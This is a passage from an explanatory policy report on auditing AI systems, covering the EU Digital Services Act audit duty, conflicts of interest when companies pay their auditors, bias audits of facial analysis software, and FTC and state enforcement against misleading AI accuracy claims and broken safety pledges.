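The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a stronger audit duty. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit, publish the report, and respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, explaining any rejections.

For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. In the first round of reports, which companies began to publish in late 2024, several large platforms received a negative overall opinion although they had passed on most duties. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how serious the failures were, and readers have to look at the individual findings.

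The auditors, mostly large accounting firms, also hedged their opinions. Some gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were in the areas that worried it most. Where the law used vague terms such as "timely", auditors often had to rely on the audited company's own definitions.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for not giving researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The fine shows that a regulator can punish a company for refusing access, but it is weaker evidence for audits because the Commission set out its preliminary case in July 2024, before companies published their first audit reports.

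A hosted AI service falls under the DSA if it is part of a designated platform or search engine. The Commission began investigating X's use of the Grok chatbot on this basis in January 2026. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it, and the audit duty begins only after designation. The model behind the triage assistant would not qualify just because a vendor builds software on it.

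### Who pays the auditor?

In nearly all the audits described so far, the audited company chooses the auditor and usually pays them, which creates a conflict of interest. The DSA limits this conflict by barring auditors who have sold the company related services in the previous year, and by forbidding fees that depend on the result. Neither rule stops a company from replacing an auditor it finds too strict.

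The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from pollution control. In a 2013 study of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues let some plants choose and pay their auditors as usual. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Auditors chosen by the plants reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

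The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a company's safety culture. But a state could apply most of the design to AI audits by collecting fees from developers, assigning auditors itself and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur observe that New York's rules leave it largely to auditors to decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude some past data if the report discloses this. With standards this vague, two honest auditors could reach different results for the same tool, and a dishonest one could choose the method that produced the more favorable result.

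Thin staffing probably explains less of the weak enforcement than it seems to. New York City's review of 32 companies missed most of the problems partly because staff did not use help available to them. With more staff, the city could have reviewed more companies, but it might have missed most of their problems too.

Audits have also led to fixes, sometimes without any legal duty. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph and found it did worst on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, all three companies' software had improved. Microsoft's error rate for these women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group.

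Those researchers had only black-box access and no contract with the companies. They named the products, published a number anyone could compare, and retested later. Confidential testing can work too. OpenAI says it took one business day to fix the weaknesses CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The hospital would benefit most from a mixture of the two, in which the vendor learned of a dangerous fault immediately and the public later learned whether the vendor had fixed it.

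### Can breaking a voluntary pledge count as deception?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company made those statements voluntarily. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary schemes for protecting Europeans' personal data.

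It has applied the same law to AI products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in testing. State officials have similar powers. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. The company had claimed a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to describe its products' accuracy more carefully.

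A broken safety pledge would usually be harder to punish. A company that says it "aims" to test its models has promised little, and one that made a sincere promise and later changed its mind may not have deceived anyone when it made the promise. The FTC would also have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers. The companies that promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by 31 December made a clearer commitment. If one of them falsely told customers in January that it had an auditor, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

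Even then, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC can also withdraw an order, as it did in December 2025 when it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. No FTC case against a frontier developer for breaking a voluntary safety pledge seems to have become public by early December 2026.

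California's SB 53 offers a more direct route, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework without proving that it misled consumers. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said the framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed this and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case. To win one, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a rule that OpenAI wrote and could clarify or weaken in the next version of the framework.
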